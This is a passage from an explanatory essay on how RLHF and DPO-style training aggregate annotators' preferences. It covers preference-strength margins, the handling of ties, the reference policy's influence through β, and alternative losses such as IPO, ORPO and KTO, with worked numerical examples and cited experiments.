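Both scales helped most where people had strong preferences, but the overall gain was only about half a percentage point. The overall difference of 0.1 points between the scales is hardly a reason to prefer one, although they produce opposite winners in the example of the 60 and the 40. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy matters most when the answers are clearly different. This argument favours the large margins, but it already assumes that strong preferences should take priority. Touvron and colleagues also found that margins, especially large ones, pushed the scores towards two extremes, and they warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift.

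Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, it helped less as the team scaled up. Part of the reason may be that responses from better models differ less in quality. During Llama 2's development, the share of "negligibly better" labels rose sharply as the models improved, and those labels had a margin of zero. Lambert adds that using preference strength has never become standard practice.

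Researchers have continued to look for cheaper ways to set margins. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 label the strength of preferences in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using four levels much like Meta's. Margins from these labels raised a small reward model's accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%. The paper also proposes a method that needs no strength labels. If a pair's score gap is smaller than the average gap in its training batch, the method uses that average as the pair's margin.

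Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid rating scales in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* by showing a judge two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. The model's current gap for the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one. They added this to DPO and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset that AI models had scored. A separate reward model scored its answers above ordinary DPO's in 62.4% of cases, compared with 61.3% for margins taken directly from the dataset's scores, 54.9% for a fixed margin of 1, and 53.7% for the loss that multiplies by strength. With labels from GPT-4.1 on a smaller dataset, the new method reached 62.2% and score margins 56.9%.

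These gains are larger than Llama 2's, but AI models both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people are better off. It also shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure. A second version of the method, which represented every comparison equally, predicted the dataset's preferences much better than ordinary DPO (80% against 71%). This accuracy did not fall when the researchers replaced the strength labels with random ones, so the improvement probably came from how they had sampled the comparisons.

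Response time could indicate the strength of a preference without any extra questions, since people tend to choose faster when they like one option much more. But an annotator may also be slow because the answers are long or hard to read, or because they were interrupted. A developer would need to correct for these delays, and even then a quick choice might show only that the decision was easy, such as when one answer contains an obvious but minor error.

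### What does a fixed margin do?

Some losses use the same margin for every comparison, however strong the preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as a common extension of the Bradley-Terry loss. SimPO, a 2024 relative of DPO that needs no reference policy, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token and uses a fixed margin.

A fixed margin contains no information about strength, but it still changes the result when people disagree. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, the plain loss gives A a lead of 0.41. With a margin of 1 for everyone, the condition becomes

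$$60\,\sigma(1-z) = 40\,\sigma(1+z)$$

and the lead is 0.73. The model now implies that 68% of people prefer A. With only two answers, an even reference policy and a β of 0.5, the best policy would give A 81% of the time instead of 69%. For the hundred annotators, the same margin raises Hedged's lead over Direct from 0.53 to 0.75. If all annotators agree, a wider gap may simply make the model more robust to small errors in its scores, but if they disagree it also gives the losing side less of what it wants.

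### Can anyone compare one person's strength of feeling with another's?

To add up benefits, a developer needs a unit that means the same for everyone, but people's choices cannot provide one. In the model Gölz and colleagues use, someone with a κ of 5 and a benefit gap of 0.2 chooses the better answer 73% of the time, and so does someone with a κ of 1 and a gap of 1, because the rate depends only on the product of the two numbers. Gölz and colleagues, like Brodkey and colleagues, give everybody the same κ. This in effect treats consistency as the measure of how much people care, so a decisive annotator counts as caring more than a hesitant or tired one. That is a reasonable simplification for a theorem, but it would be a questionable reason to give one person more influence over a chatbot.

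The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation can show whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another, so any comparison rests on a value judgment. John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people constantly make such comparisons by imagining themselves with someone else's position and tastes. Both have a point. It is hard to deny that losing a chance of college matters more to a student than reading an irrelevant sentence does to a richer student, but there is no similar way to compare how much two people's tastes in jokes matter to them.

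A common compromise is to stretch everyone's scale so that their worst answer counts as 0 and their favourite as 1. Suppose the 55 of the hundred annotators who favour Direct place Hedged at $x$ on that scale. Direct then averages 0.55 and Hedged averages $0.45 + 0.55x$, so Hedged is better if $x$ is above 0.18. A developer could check this by asking one extra question. Stretching gives everyone the same maximum influence, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Someone who finds all three answers nearly equally good would count as much as someone whose health depends on the choice.

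Strength labels are also hard to compare between annotators, though this is less obvious. One annotator may often choose "significantly better" while another rarely does. Chittepu and colleagues note that even annotators who agree on which answer is better may assign inconsistent scores. Their method doesn't need numerical scores, and if one person judges both comparisons, it can rank them by the strength of that person's preference. But it doesn't show whether Ann's strongest preference is stronger than Bob's. A developer could adjust each annotator's labels to have the same average and spread, but this would treat an annotator who exaggerates the same as one who really has more at stake.

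Strength labels also reward exaggeration. On Llama 2's large scale, B beat A because 40 people called it significantly better. If 18 of the 60 who favour A also called their choice significantly better, A would win again. If all hundred people used that label, the effects would not cancel out, and A would lead by 2.32, more than five times its lead under the plain loss, which ignores strength.

One defence against exaggeration is to combine people's estimates using a median instead of an average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites one such method, the Median-of-MLEs, which Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed to deal with annotators who manipulate their labels. It is approximately proof against manipulation. A median hardly moves when someone at one end of the range moves further out, whether that person is exaggerating or sincere,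 so the method also ignores some real differences in strength of preference.

### The case for one person, one vote

These difficulties are practical reasons to ignore strength, but there is also a principled one. In an election, a fanatic's ballot counts as much as a lukewarm voter's, and few people think this is only because officials can't measure enthusiasm. Equal votes express the idea that each person has an equal claim to decide, whatever their temperament. Siththaranjan and colleagues' worry about following the people with the most extreme preferences also favors ignoring strength.

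The strength of a preference is also a poor guide to what people are owed. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1975 that a person's willingness to give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god does not give him as strong a claim to help with the monument as a hungry person has to food. Conversely, people who have learned to expect little may report weak preferences about things that matter a great deal to them. For example, speakers of a minority language who have long used a chatbot that serves them badly may have stopped minding, and a loss that weights preferences by strength would then count their complaints for less.

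But giving every comparison the same weight still takes a position on the question, because for a choice between two answers it leads to the same result as assuming that everybody has the same amount at stake. In the Pell Grant example, that assumption is false, and the developer can know this without asking anyone how strongly they feel. Elections also have safeguards that a reward model lacks. Constitutions protect some interests from majority vote, and legislators who feel strongly about one issue can gain votes on it by offering their support on another.

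A developer can build a similar safeguard by counting votes equally on tone and style and adding a separate rule for matters such as financial aid or urgent medical information. The importance of the interest would then justify the rule, and other people could examine and dispute that justification. No annotator could gain influence by claiming to feel more strongly. This works only for interests that somebody has thought of in advance. For other interests, strength labels may still be a useful warning. If 40 people call an answer significantly worse and 60 barely care, a developer can look into what the 40 object to before choosing a margin.

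## How should the loss treat people who see no difference?

Some annotators read two answers and report that neither is better. The Bradley-Terry loss has no outcome for a tie, so the developer has to decide what to do with these reports. A sensible decision depends on what the annotator meant.

### Four meanings of a tie

An annotator may find two answers equally good, such as two clear explanations that differ only in wording, or equally bad, perhaps because both cite a court case that doesn't exist. An annotator without legal training may be unable to tell which of two readings of a contract is better. Or an annotator may understand both answers but find them not comparable, as when one reply to a grieving user offers practical help with the funeral and the other offers comfort. Philosophers distinguish this last case from equality by imagining a small improvement. If the two replies were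 equally good, fixing a typo in one would make it the better reply, but most people still couldn't rank them after the fix.

When an annotator sees no difference between two answers, both may be good, and the model can give either one. If both are bad, it should give neither, but the loss uses only the gap between the two scores, so a gap of zero doesn't show whether both scores should be high or low. An annotator who can't tell which answer is better may be looking at one right answer and one wrong one, which an expert could tell apart. If the answers aren't comparable, an expert can't help, and it may be better to ask users what kind of reply they want.

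Datasets that record all four cases as "tie" lose these distinctions, and finer labels recover only some of them. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has one label for equally good answers and another for "both bad / cannot judge", which still mixes wrong answers with ones the annotator couldn't assess. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) proposes recording how far an annotator favours an answer, opposes it and hesitates, as three numbers that add up to 1. But an annotator who doesn't understand the answer and one who is torn about it would both record hesitation.

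Annotators also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator never called a tie and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. When both the judge and the speakers picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time, so most of their disagreement was about whether there was a winner.

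Many developers avoid these problems by making annotators choose. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that annotation guidelines usually rule ties out. Suppose that of 100 people, 30 prefer answer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. If the 60 have to choose and do so at random, A wins by about 60 to 40, the same result as in a group where 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. But they may not choose at random. If more than 40 of them pick B because it is longer, B wins even though three times as many people prefer A.

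Even when people are free to report a tie, the preferences they state can be close to ties. Annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could answer "about the same", but when ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", because the milder preferences were too inconsistent.

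### Dropping, halving and modelling ties

Where annotators may report ties, the usual practice is to drop them. Meta did this for Llama 3, discarding pairs of similar answers before DPO. Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each answer, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as an existing way to rank chatbots from users' votes. In training, a developer can enter the pair twice, once in each direction, at half weight. If $d$ is A's lead in score, the tie then adds

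$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$$

to the loss. This is smallest when $d$ is zero, so every tie pulls the two scores together. The link with the Borda rule survives, provided that ties count as half a win there too, as Halpern and colleagues suggest.

A third option is to give ties a probability of their own. The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that people report a preference only when the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold α:

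$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A)=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The remaining probability belongs to ties. In this model the ratio of wins to losses is no longer $e^d$, which violates Luce's condition on choices. Davidson's model of 1970 keeps that ratio, and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of a win and a loss:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(A \sim B)=2\nu\sqrt{P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)}$$

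A larger ν means more ties. When α or ν is zero, both models reduce to Bradley-Terry.

For the hundred people above, dropping the ties leaves 30 votes against 10, for a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. Splitting the ties evenly gives 60 against 40, for a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41. Rao-Kupper requires $\sigma(d-\alpha)=0.3$ and $\sigma(-d-\alpha)=0.1$, which gives a gap of 0.67 and a threshold of 1.52. Under Davidson, $e^d$ must equal 30/10, so the gap is 1.10 again. The table shows the ideal DPO policy for each gap if the reference policy gives A and B equal probability.

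| Treatment of the 60 | Score gap | Odds for A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1.10 | 59,049 to 1 | 90% |
| Half a win each | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 69% |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.67 | 854 to 1 | 79% |
| Davidson | 1.10 | 59,049 to 1 | 90% |

The methods diverge further when nearly everyone is indifferent. Suppose 3 people in 10,000 prefer A, 1 prefers B and the rest see no difference. Dropping the ties and using Davidson's model both still give a gap of 1.10, while counting each tie as half a win for each option gives 0.0004. The Rao-Kupper model gives 0.55, because under that model indifferent people can at most halve the gap.

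These figures for the two tie models assume that α and ν fit this one pair exactly, but a developer normally sets one value for all pairs. Chen and colleagues chose values at which equally good answers tie half the time (α = ln 3 and ν = 1). With those values, the gap for the hundred people falls to 0.50 under Rao-Kupper and 0.81 under Davidson. Sixty ties are more than either model then predicts, so training pulls the scores closer together to make ties more likely. The choice of α or ν therefore determines how much the indifferent people count.

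With only two answers, A comes first whether the developer drops ties or halves them, but with three the order can change. Suppose annotators compare a third answer, C, only with B, and prefer it by 62 to 38 with no ties. C then leads B by 0.49. A leads B by 1.10 if the developer drops ties, which puts A above C, but by only 0.41 if the developer halves them, which puts C first. Dropping ties favours an answer that few people object to and most don't care about, while halving them favours one that pleases more people but also annoys more.

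### What happens when DPO learns from ties?

Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarising. No large preference dataset with human-labelled ties existed at the time, so they constructed their own ties. For Chinese-English translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence, then scored each one against a human translation using BLEURT, an automatic measure. The best and worst translations became a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO. Then, for each post, they labelled as tied the pair of summaries that this model scored most alike.

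Ordinary DPO, which treated the answer with the slightly higher score as the winner, did worse with the tied pairs than without them. This supports the habit of dropping them. The tie models avoided most of this damage. The table gives each method's best BLEURT score on Chinese-English translation and the smallest divergence from the reference policy at which the method reached it. It leaves out one DPO run that scored higher by writing repetitive translations three times as long as the human ones.

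| Training | BLEURT | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO, with ties | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 | 13.3 |

The tie models matched ordinary DPO while changing the model less than half as much. On summaries, at a divergence of about 10, an automatic judge preferred the Davidson version's output to human-written summaries in 67.2% of cases, compared with 63.7% for ordinary DPO, a difference of only nine summaries out of 256. The results for French-English translation were less encouraging, because at several settings the Rao-Kupper models wrote translations 20% to 60% longer than the human ones.

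Training on ties also changed how the models classified new pairs. At a β of 0.1, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties under the Rao-Kupper rule. It often gave one of two equally good translations nearly all the probability of winning. Training with Rao-Kupper changed the figures to 75% for clear pairs and 72% for ties.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that their version did better than DPO in translation and mathematics. The same loss term covered ties in both tests, but Chen's conference slides show that "tie" meant something different in each. In mathematics, a tied pair was two correct solutions, so the answers were equally good. In translation, it was two answers that different quality measures ranked in opposite orders, which is closer to not being comparable.

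Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, used a Rao-Kupper loss with a threshold of 0.5 on answers that GPT-4 had scored, counting equal scores as ties. They trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on sets of 20,000 pairs with 0% to 30% ties. Their method predicted preferences more accurately than DPO, but they tested this only on pairs with a clear winner, so the result doesn't show whether the models learned to show no preference between tied answers. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Rao-Kupper outside DPO, to turn tournaments between a model's moral arguments, many of which end in ties, into scores for reinforcement learning.

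### A fixed margin is half of a tie model

Guo and colleagues' method beat DPO even on data without ties. On such data its loss is $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, the ordinary loss with a fixed margin. Chen and colleagues point out the same overlap between their Rao-Kupper loss and a version of DPO with a constant offset.

A developer who uses a fixed margin is therefore using the Rao-Kupper formula for wins without its formula for ties. With a margin of 1 and equal scores, each answer wins with probability 0.27, so the formula implies that 46% of such comparisons should be ties. The developer has usually thrown those ties away, though they would have kept the scores closer together. If the hundred people's 60 ties are left out and the threshold stays at 1.52, the gap between the scores rises from 0.67 to 2.25. At a β of 0.1, that raises the odds for A from 854 to 1 to nearly 6 billion to 1.

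### Ties that a developer makes on purpose

Some researchers create ties to teach a model what to ignore. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* summarises the theory that preference training makes a model favour every feature that correlates with good answers in the data, even with unlimited and correctly labelled comparisons. To counter this, researchers add pairs of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant features and label them at random or in both directions, which amounts to counting each tie as half a win for each answer.

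Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, tested which ties work best. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while seven other details, such as the building's age, were only correlated with quality in the training data. In the test, those seven details favored the worse hotel. The model chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time when trained with 500 random ties, and 92.1% of the time when trained with the 500 ties on which an earlier model had shown the strongest preference, because a model learns nothing from a tie on which it is already indifferent. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) goes further and labels the option that goes against the unwanted habit as preferred in every such pair, so the data record a preference that nobody holds.

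In the hotel task, the researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had defined quality themselves. Real answers have no such definition. A developer who declares Direct and Hedged tied because they contain the same information would be overruling all one hundred annotators in that example, since each of them preferred one or the other. A tie imposed this way reflects the developer's view of what should matter and needs its own justification.

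### Should indifferent people moderate the outcome?

The case for leaving the choice to the 40 who care is that the other 60 lose nothing either way. Elections don't count an abstention as half a vote for each candidate, and welfare economists often accept the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. Halving the ties also gives fewer people the answer they prefer. At a β of 0.5, an average of 24 of the 40 get it, compared with 28 when the ties are dropped. Only the 10 who prefer B gain from halving. A developer may have good reasons to protect them, but the number of indifferent people is an odd measure of how much protection those 10 need.

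The case for moderation is strongest when ties are evidence that the difference is small. If 60 of 100 careful readers see no difference, there probably isn't much of one, and some of the other 40 may be reacting to noise. Every departure from the reference policy also risks damage elsewhere, like the repetitive translations in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and that risk is harder to justify for an improvement most people don't notice. Moderation also limits the influence of tiny groups. Without it, the 4 people in 10,000 who had a preference would shape the model as strongly as 4,000 who split the same way.

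Neither argument fits all four kinds of tie. If the 60 found both answers equally good, it seems right to let the people with a preference decide which answer the model moves toward, and to let the size of that group determine how far it moves. If the 60 couldn't tell which answer was better, counting each report as half a win for each side would treat ignorance as support for an even split. A developer should ask someone who can judge. If they found both answers bad, neither dropping nor halving ties records their objection, and the developer needs to add a better answer to the comparison.

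## How much say should the starting model have?

Adding a better answer to the comparisons does not guarantee that the trained model will give it, even if most annotators prefer it. The outcome also depends on the reference policy (the model before preference training) and on β, which sets how strongly training pulls the model towards that policy.

### The reference policy as a block of votes

Let an answer's strength be the exponential of its fitted score, $s(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)}$. In the ideal solution that RLHF and DPO share, an answer's final probability is proportional to its reference probability times its strength to the power 1/β. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, this means

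$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot \left(\frac{s(x,a)}{s(x,b)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The annotators determine each response's strength, and the reference policy sets the starting odds between responses. Training multiplies those odds by the ratio of the strengths raised to the power 1/β. For the hundred annotators, Hedged scores 0.53 more than Direct, so it is about 1.7 times as strong. At a β of 0.1 the exponent is 10, which raises that ratio to about 200, so Direct stays ahead only if the reference policy favours it by more than about 200 to 1. At a β of 0.5 the exponent is 2, and Direct stays ahead if the reference policy favours it by 2.9 to 1.

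When the reference policy gives Hedged, Direct and Refusal equal probability, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers Hedged's share from 99.5% to 72%. Direct then gets 25% and Refusal 3%.

If the starting model favours an answer strongly enough, that answer can stay ahead even of one that every annotator prefers. All hundred annotators prefer Hedged to Refusal, but the fitted strengths differ only by a factor of 4.6. At a β of 0.1, this becomes a factor of about 4 million in favour of Hedged. If the starting model favours Refusal by more than that, the trained model will still refuse more often than it hedges.

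With only two answers, the ratio of strengths is the ratio of votes, so we can express the influence of the reference policy as a required majority. The table shows what share of annotators must prefer an answer before it becomes more likely than one the reference policy favours.

| Reference odds against the answer | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 51.7% | 66.6% | 96.9% |
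| 1 million to 1 | 53.4% | 79.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 trillion to 1 | 58.0% | 96.2% | 99.99999% |

Odds like those in the last row occur in real models. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, calculated how open models divide their probability among four candidate answers from an OpenAI dataset, in which about 17 people ranked the answers to each prompt. For one prompt, Mistral NeMo gave nearly all the probability to a single answer. The other three had shares of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻¹⁴ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, and in another case the lowest share was 6 × 10⁻⁵¹. If 16 of 17 people preferred the 10⁻¹⁴ answer to the most probable one, a model trained with a β of 0.1 would still produce it only about 1% of the time.

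The gaps are so large because small differences per word multiply over a whole answer. If a model gives the words in one 200-word answer an average probability of 0.70 and the words in another 200-word answer 0.65, the first answer is nearly 3 million times as likely. Length matters even more, since every extra word multiplies the probability by another number below 1.

However, these figures are for single texts, and a model can express the same view in many ways. There may be millions of ways to word a direct answer and only a few to word a refusal, so a particular refusal can be far more likely than any particular direct answer, even in a model that seldom refuses. The relevant reference probability for a kind of answer is the total over all its wordings, and these totals are usually much closer together.

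Holliday and colleagues also checked the formula by training three open models with DPO, and the results matched it closely. They suggest thinking of the reference policy as a prior belief that the annotators' votes update. A prior normally matters less as evidence accumulates, but the fitted strengths depend only on how the votes split, so ten thousand annotators who split like the original hundred would move the model no further. A developer who thinks the starting model should matter less when there are more annotators has to lower β.

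### Whose habits does the reference carry?

The reference policy reflects the habits of everyone whose text shaped it. Most of that text comes from the initial training data, which gives more weight to people who publish a lot online. The example answers used in fine-tuning add the habits of the contractors or AI model that wrote them. Lambert notes that the reference can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. In that case it already contains the preferences of an earlier group of annotators, which are in effect counted again.

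Stanford's course applies this to its AI assistant for conference reviewers. A reference policy trained on all past reviews favours the habits of prolific reviewers, who tend to be senior researchers, people at leading institutions and native English speakers. The course calls this a status quo bias. It proposes instead fitting a reference policy to each reviewer and averaging them with equal weight, or balancing the average by group. Both options make the estimates less precise, because some reviewers have written very little.

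Suppose 10% of the reviewers wrote half of all past reviews in a terse style, while everyone else wrote in detail. A reference model trained on all the reviews gives the terse style a probability of 50%, while one that weights each reviewer equally gives it 10%. With the review-weighted reference, the terse style needs half of the annotators' votes to become as likely as the detailed style, whatever the value of β. With the reviewer-weighted reference, it needs 55.5% of the votes at a β of 0.1 and 75% at a β of 0.5.

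### Why keep an anchor at all?

The case against anchoring to the starting model is that nobody chose its habits as a standard. If the model learned to answer medical questions evasively, it will keep doing so by default unless more than a simple majority of people want plain answers. Voters sometimes accept such a rule for changing a constitution, but they can at least read the constitution it protects.

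An anchor is useful mostly because the data is limited. Annotators compare a tiny fraction of the texts a model could write, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Raheja and Pochhi describe how, as a policy moves away from its reference, the reward model's score typically keeps rising while the true quality rises at first and then falls. Lambert's examples of this include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. He says that limiting divergence from a reference policy is still the most popular restraint in 2026.

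These are good reasons to stay close to the reference policy's grammar and knowledge, but much weaker reasons to preserve its opinions or its tendency to refuse. The penalty applies to all of these. A fluent answer that the starting model rarely gave, perhaps because few people with that view wrote much online, is penalized as much as a garbled answer with the same reference probability. Moving the model towards that view requires a lower β, which also weakens the protection against garbled text. Keeping the model close to the reference policy can also harm people whose interests this was never meant to affect, as in the earlier example where a limit on divergence steered a model towards the Odd answer.

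### What happens when developers change β?

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, on about 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to its own, with a correction for length. The table also shows how often the trained model gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in a new pair than to the other.

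| β | Mistral, quality (%) | Mistral, preferred answer likelier (%) | Tulu 2, quality (%) | Tulu 2, preferred answer likelier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | unusable text | 68.0 |

At a β of 0.1, the Mistral model had learned the preferences fairly well. In 72% of new pairs, it had raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than that of the other answer. Yet the preferred answer was the more likely one in less than half of the new pairs, because the starting model had so often given the other answer a higher probability. Length may explain part of this, since a longer answer is less probable whatever its quality. Lowering β made the preferred answer the more likely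 one in more pairs, but below a certain point the model's writing got worse.

Quality was highest at a β of 0.01 or 0.02, well below the 0.1 used for earlier DPO versions of both models. In the two-answer case, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the majority needed to overturn reference odds of 1,000 to 1 from 67% to 52%, even though the change looks like ordinary tuning. GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments, so the scores are weak evidence of how people who disagree would fare under each setting. A developer who picks β by such a score is deciding how much the starting model's habits count without having considered that question.

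Liu and colleagues also tried using a stronger model as the reference policy. With a later Mistral model as the reference, the first model's quality score rose from 16.3 to 20.3, but with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model it was 15.4. Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, improved slightly with Llama 3 as its reference, from 10.5 to 11.2. With the later Mistral model as its reference, it scored 7.9, which was worse than before training. The researchers suspect that a reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained.

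With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 1, so the reference influenced the result far more than usual. The first model scored 20.3, close to the 20.6 that its reference scored on its own. Much of the gain may therefore have come from imitating the stronger model, and a developer who trains this way takes on that model's skill along with the habits of its makers and annotators.

### What other losses put in the anchor's place

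Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) keeps the reference policy but replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the quantity that takes the place of an answer's score in DPO, which is β times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, the IPO loss is then

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - 1\big)^2$$

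The two losses differ most when a vote is unanimous, which is common because most datasets have only one vote on each pair. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, so in theory the winner overtakes the loser at any β, whatever the reference odds. IPO's loss is lowest when the winner's odds have grown by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, and it rises beyond that. At a β of 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so if the reference policy favours the loser by a million to one, a policy that minimises IPO's loss still favours the loser, even though nobody prefers it.

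When votes split, IPO follows the Borda rule more literally than DPO does. Holliday and colleagues show that if every annotator ranks all the answers, IPO multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the answer's Borda score. With $n$ answers and the loss above,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{2(n-1)}{n\,\beta}\,B(y)\right)$$

For the hundred annotators, the Borda scores of Hedged and Direct are 0.725 and 0.55. At a β of 0.1, Hedged's advantage is a factor of 10 under IPO, compared with 200 under DPO. If the starting model gives the two responses equal probability, IPO gives Hedged 91% and Direct 9%. The starting model therefore has more influence under IPO at the same β, and a developer who switches losses without adjusting β changes how much influence it has.

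Other losses drop the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that deleting it from DPO amounts to maximising the reward plus β times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. This is the same as using a reference that gives every possible text equal probability, which is not a neutral choice because nearly all possible texts are gibberish. In their experiment with the Mistral model, this version worked best at a β of 100, where its answers were about twice as long as DPO's and scored 12.8 for quality. It followed the votes more closely than the best DPO model, putting the preferred answer ahead in 70% of new pairs, but its answers were worse.

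Successful reference-free methods therefore add some other restraint, as SimPO does by averaging over an answer's length. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the winning answers and adds a second term that raises their odds relative to the losing ones. This anchors the model to the winning answers, including the habits of whoever wrote them. A model trained only to imitate the winners in the hundred annotators' 300 comparisons would give each answer in proportion to its wins: 48% Hedged, 37% Direct and 15% Refusal. The second term then shifts probability towards the answers that win more.

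ORPO had earlier beaten a DPO model trained at a β of 0.1. Liu and colleagues found that DPO did better once they lowered β, scoring 16.3 for quality against ORPO's 14.7 under comparable conditions. Removing the reference from the loss also doesn't remove the starting model's influence, because training still begins from that model's weights and usually stops before changing them much.

Another option is to update the reference policy during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which an updated reference worked better than a fixed one. Under the formula for the ideal solution, if the result of one round becomes the reference for the next, the strengths multiply again. Running $k$ rounds on the same votes therefore shifts influence from the starting model to the votes as much as dividing β by $k$ would. Suppose the starting model favours Direct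 over Hedged by 1,000 to 1 and β is 0.1. After one round Direct is still ahead by 5 to 1, but after a second round with the same votes and the same β, Hedged leads by 40 to 1.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) changes the question put to annotators. They label single answers good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The method takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more keenly. In KTO the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference policy overall. An answer's position relative to it is

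$$z = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right)$$

Training tries to make $\lambda_D\,\sigma(z)$ large for answers with a good label and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(-z)$ large for answers with a bad one. A $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$ represents loss aversion. If a share $g$ of people call an answer good, the total is

$$g\,\lambda_D\,\sigma(z) + (1-g)\,\lambda_U\,\sigma(-z)$$

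which increases with $z$ only if $g$ is greater than $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. Training therefore pushes the answer up or down depending on whether its approval passes a threshold. With equal weights the threshold is one half, and if bad labels count double it is two thirds. The curve flattens far from the reference point, which weakens the push on answers that have already moved a long way.

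Suppose each of the hundred annotators calls their last choice bad and the other two good. Direct then gets 55 good labels and 45 bad ones. Training raises Direct's probability if good and bad labels have equal weight, and lowers it if bad labels count one and a half times as much. Prospect theory doesn't justify either ratio, because it describes how a person weighs their own losses against their own gains. The ratio in KTO determines how many satisfied people make up for one dissatisfied person.

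### Should a model reproduce the spread of opinion?

All these methods produce a policy that can divide its probability among several answers. How evenly it should do so is a separate question from which answer should be most likely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where a model almost completely disregards minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and a developer maximises the reward without a penalty, the model always gives that answer.

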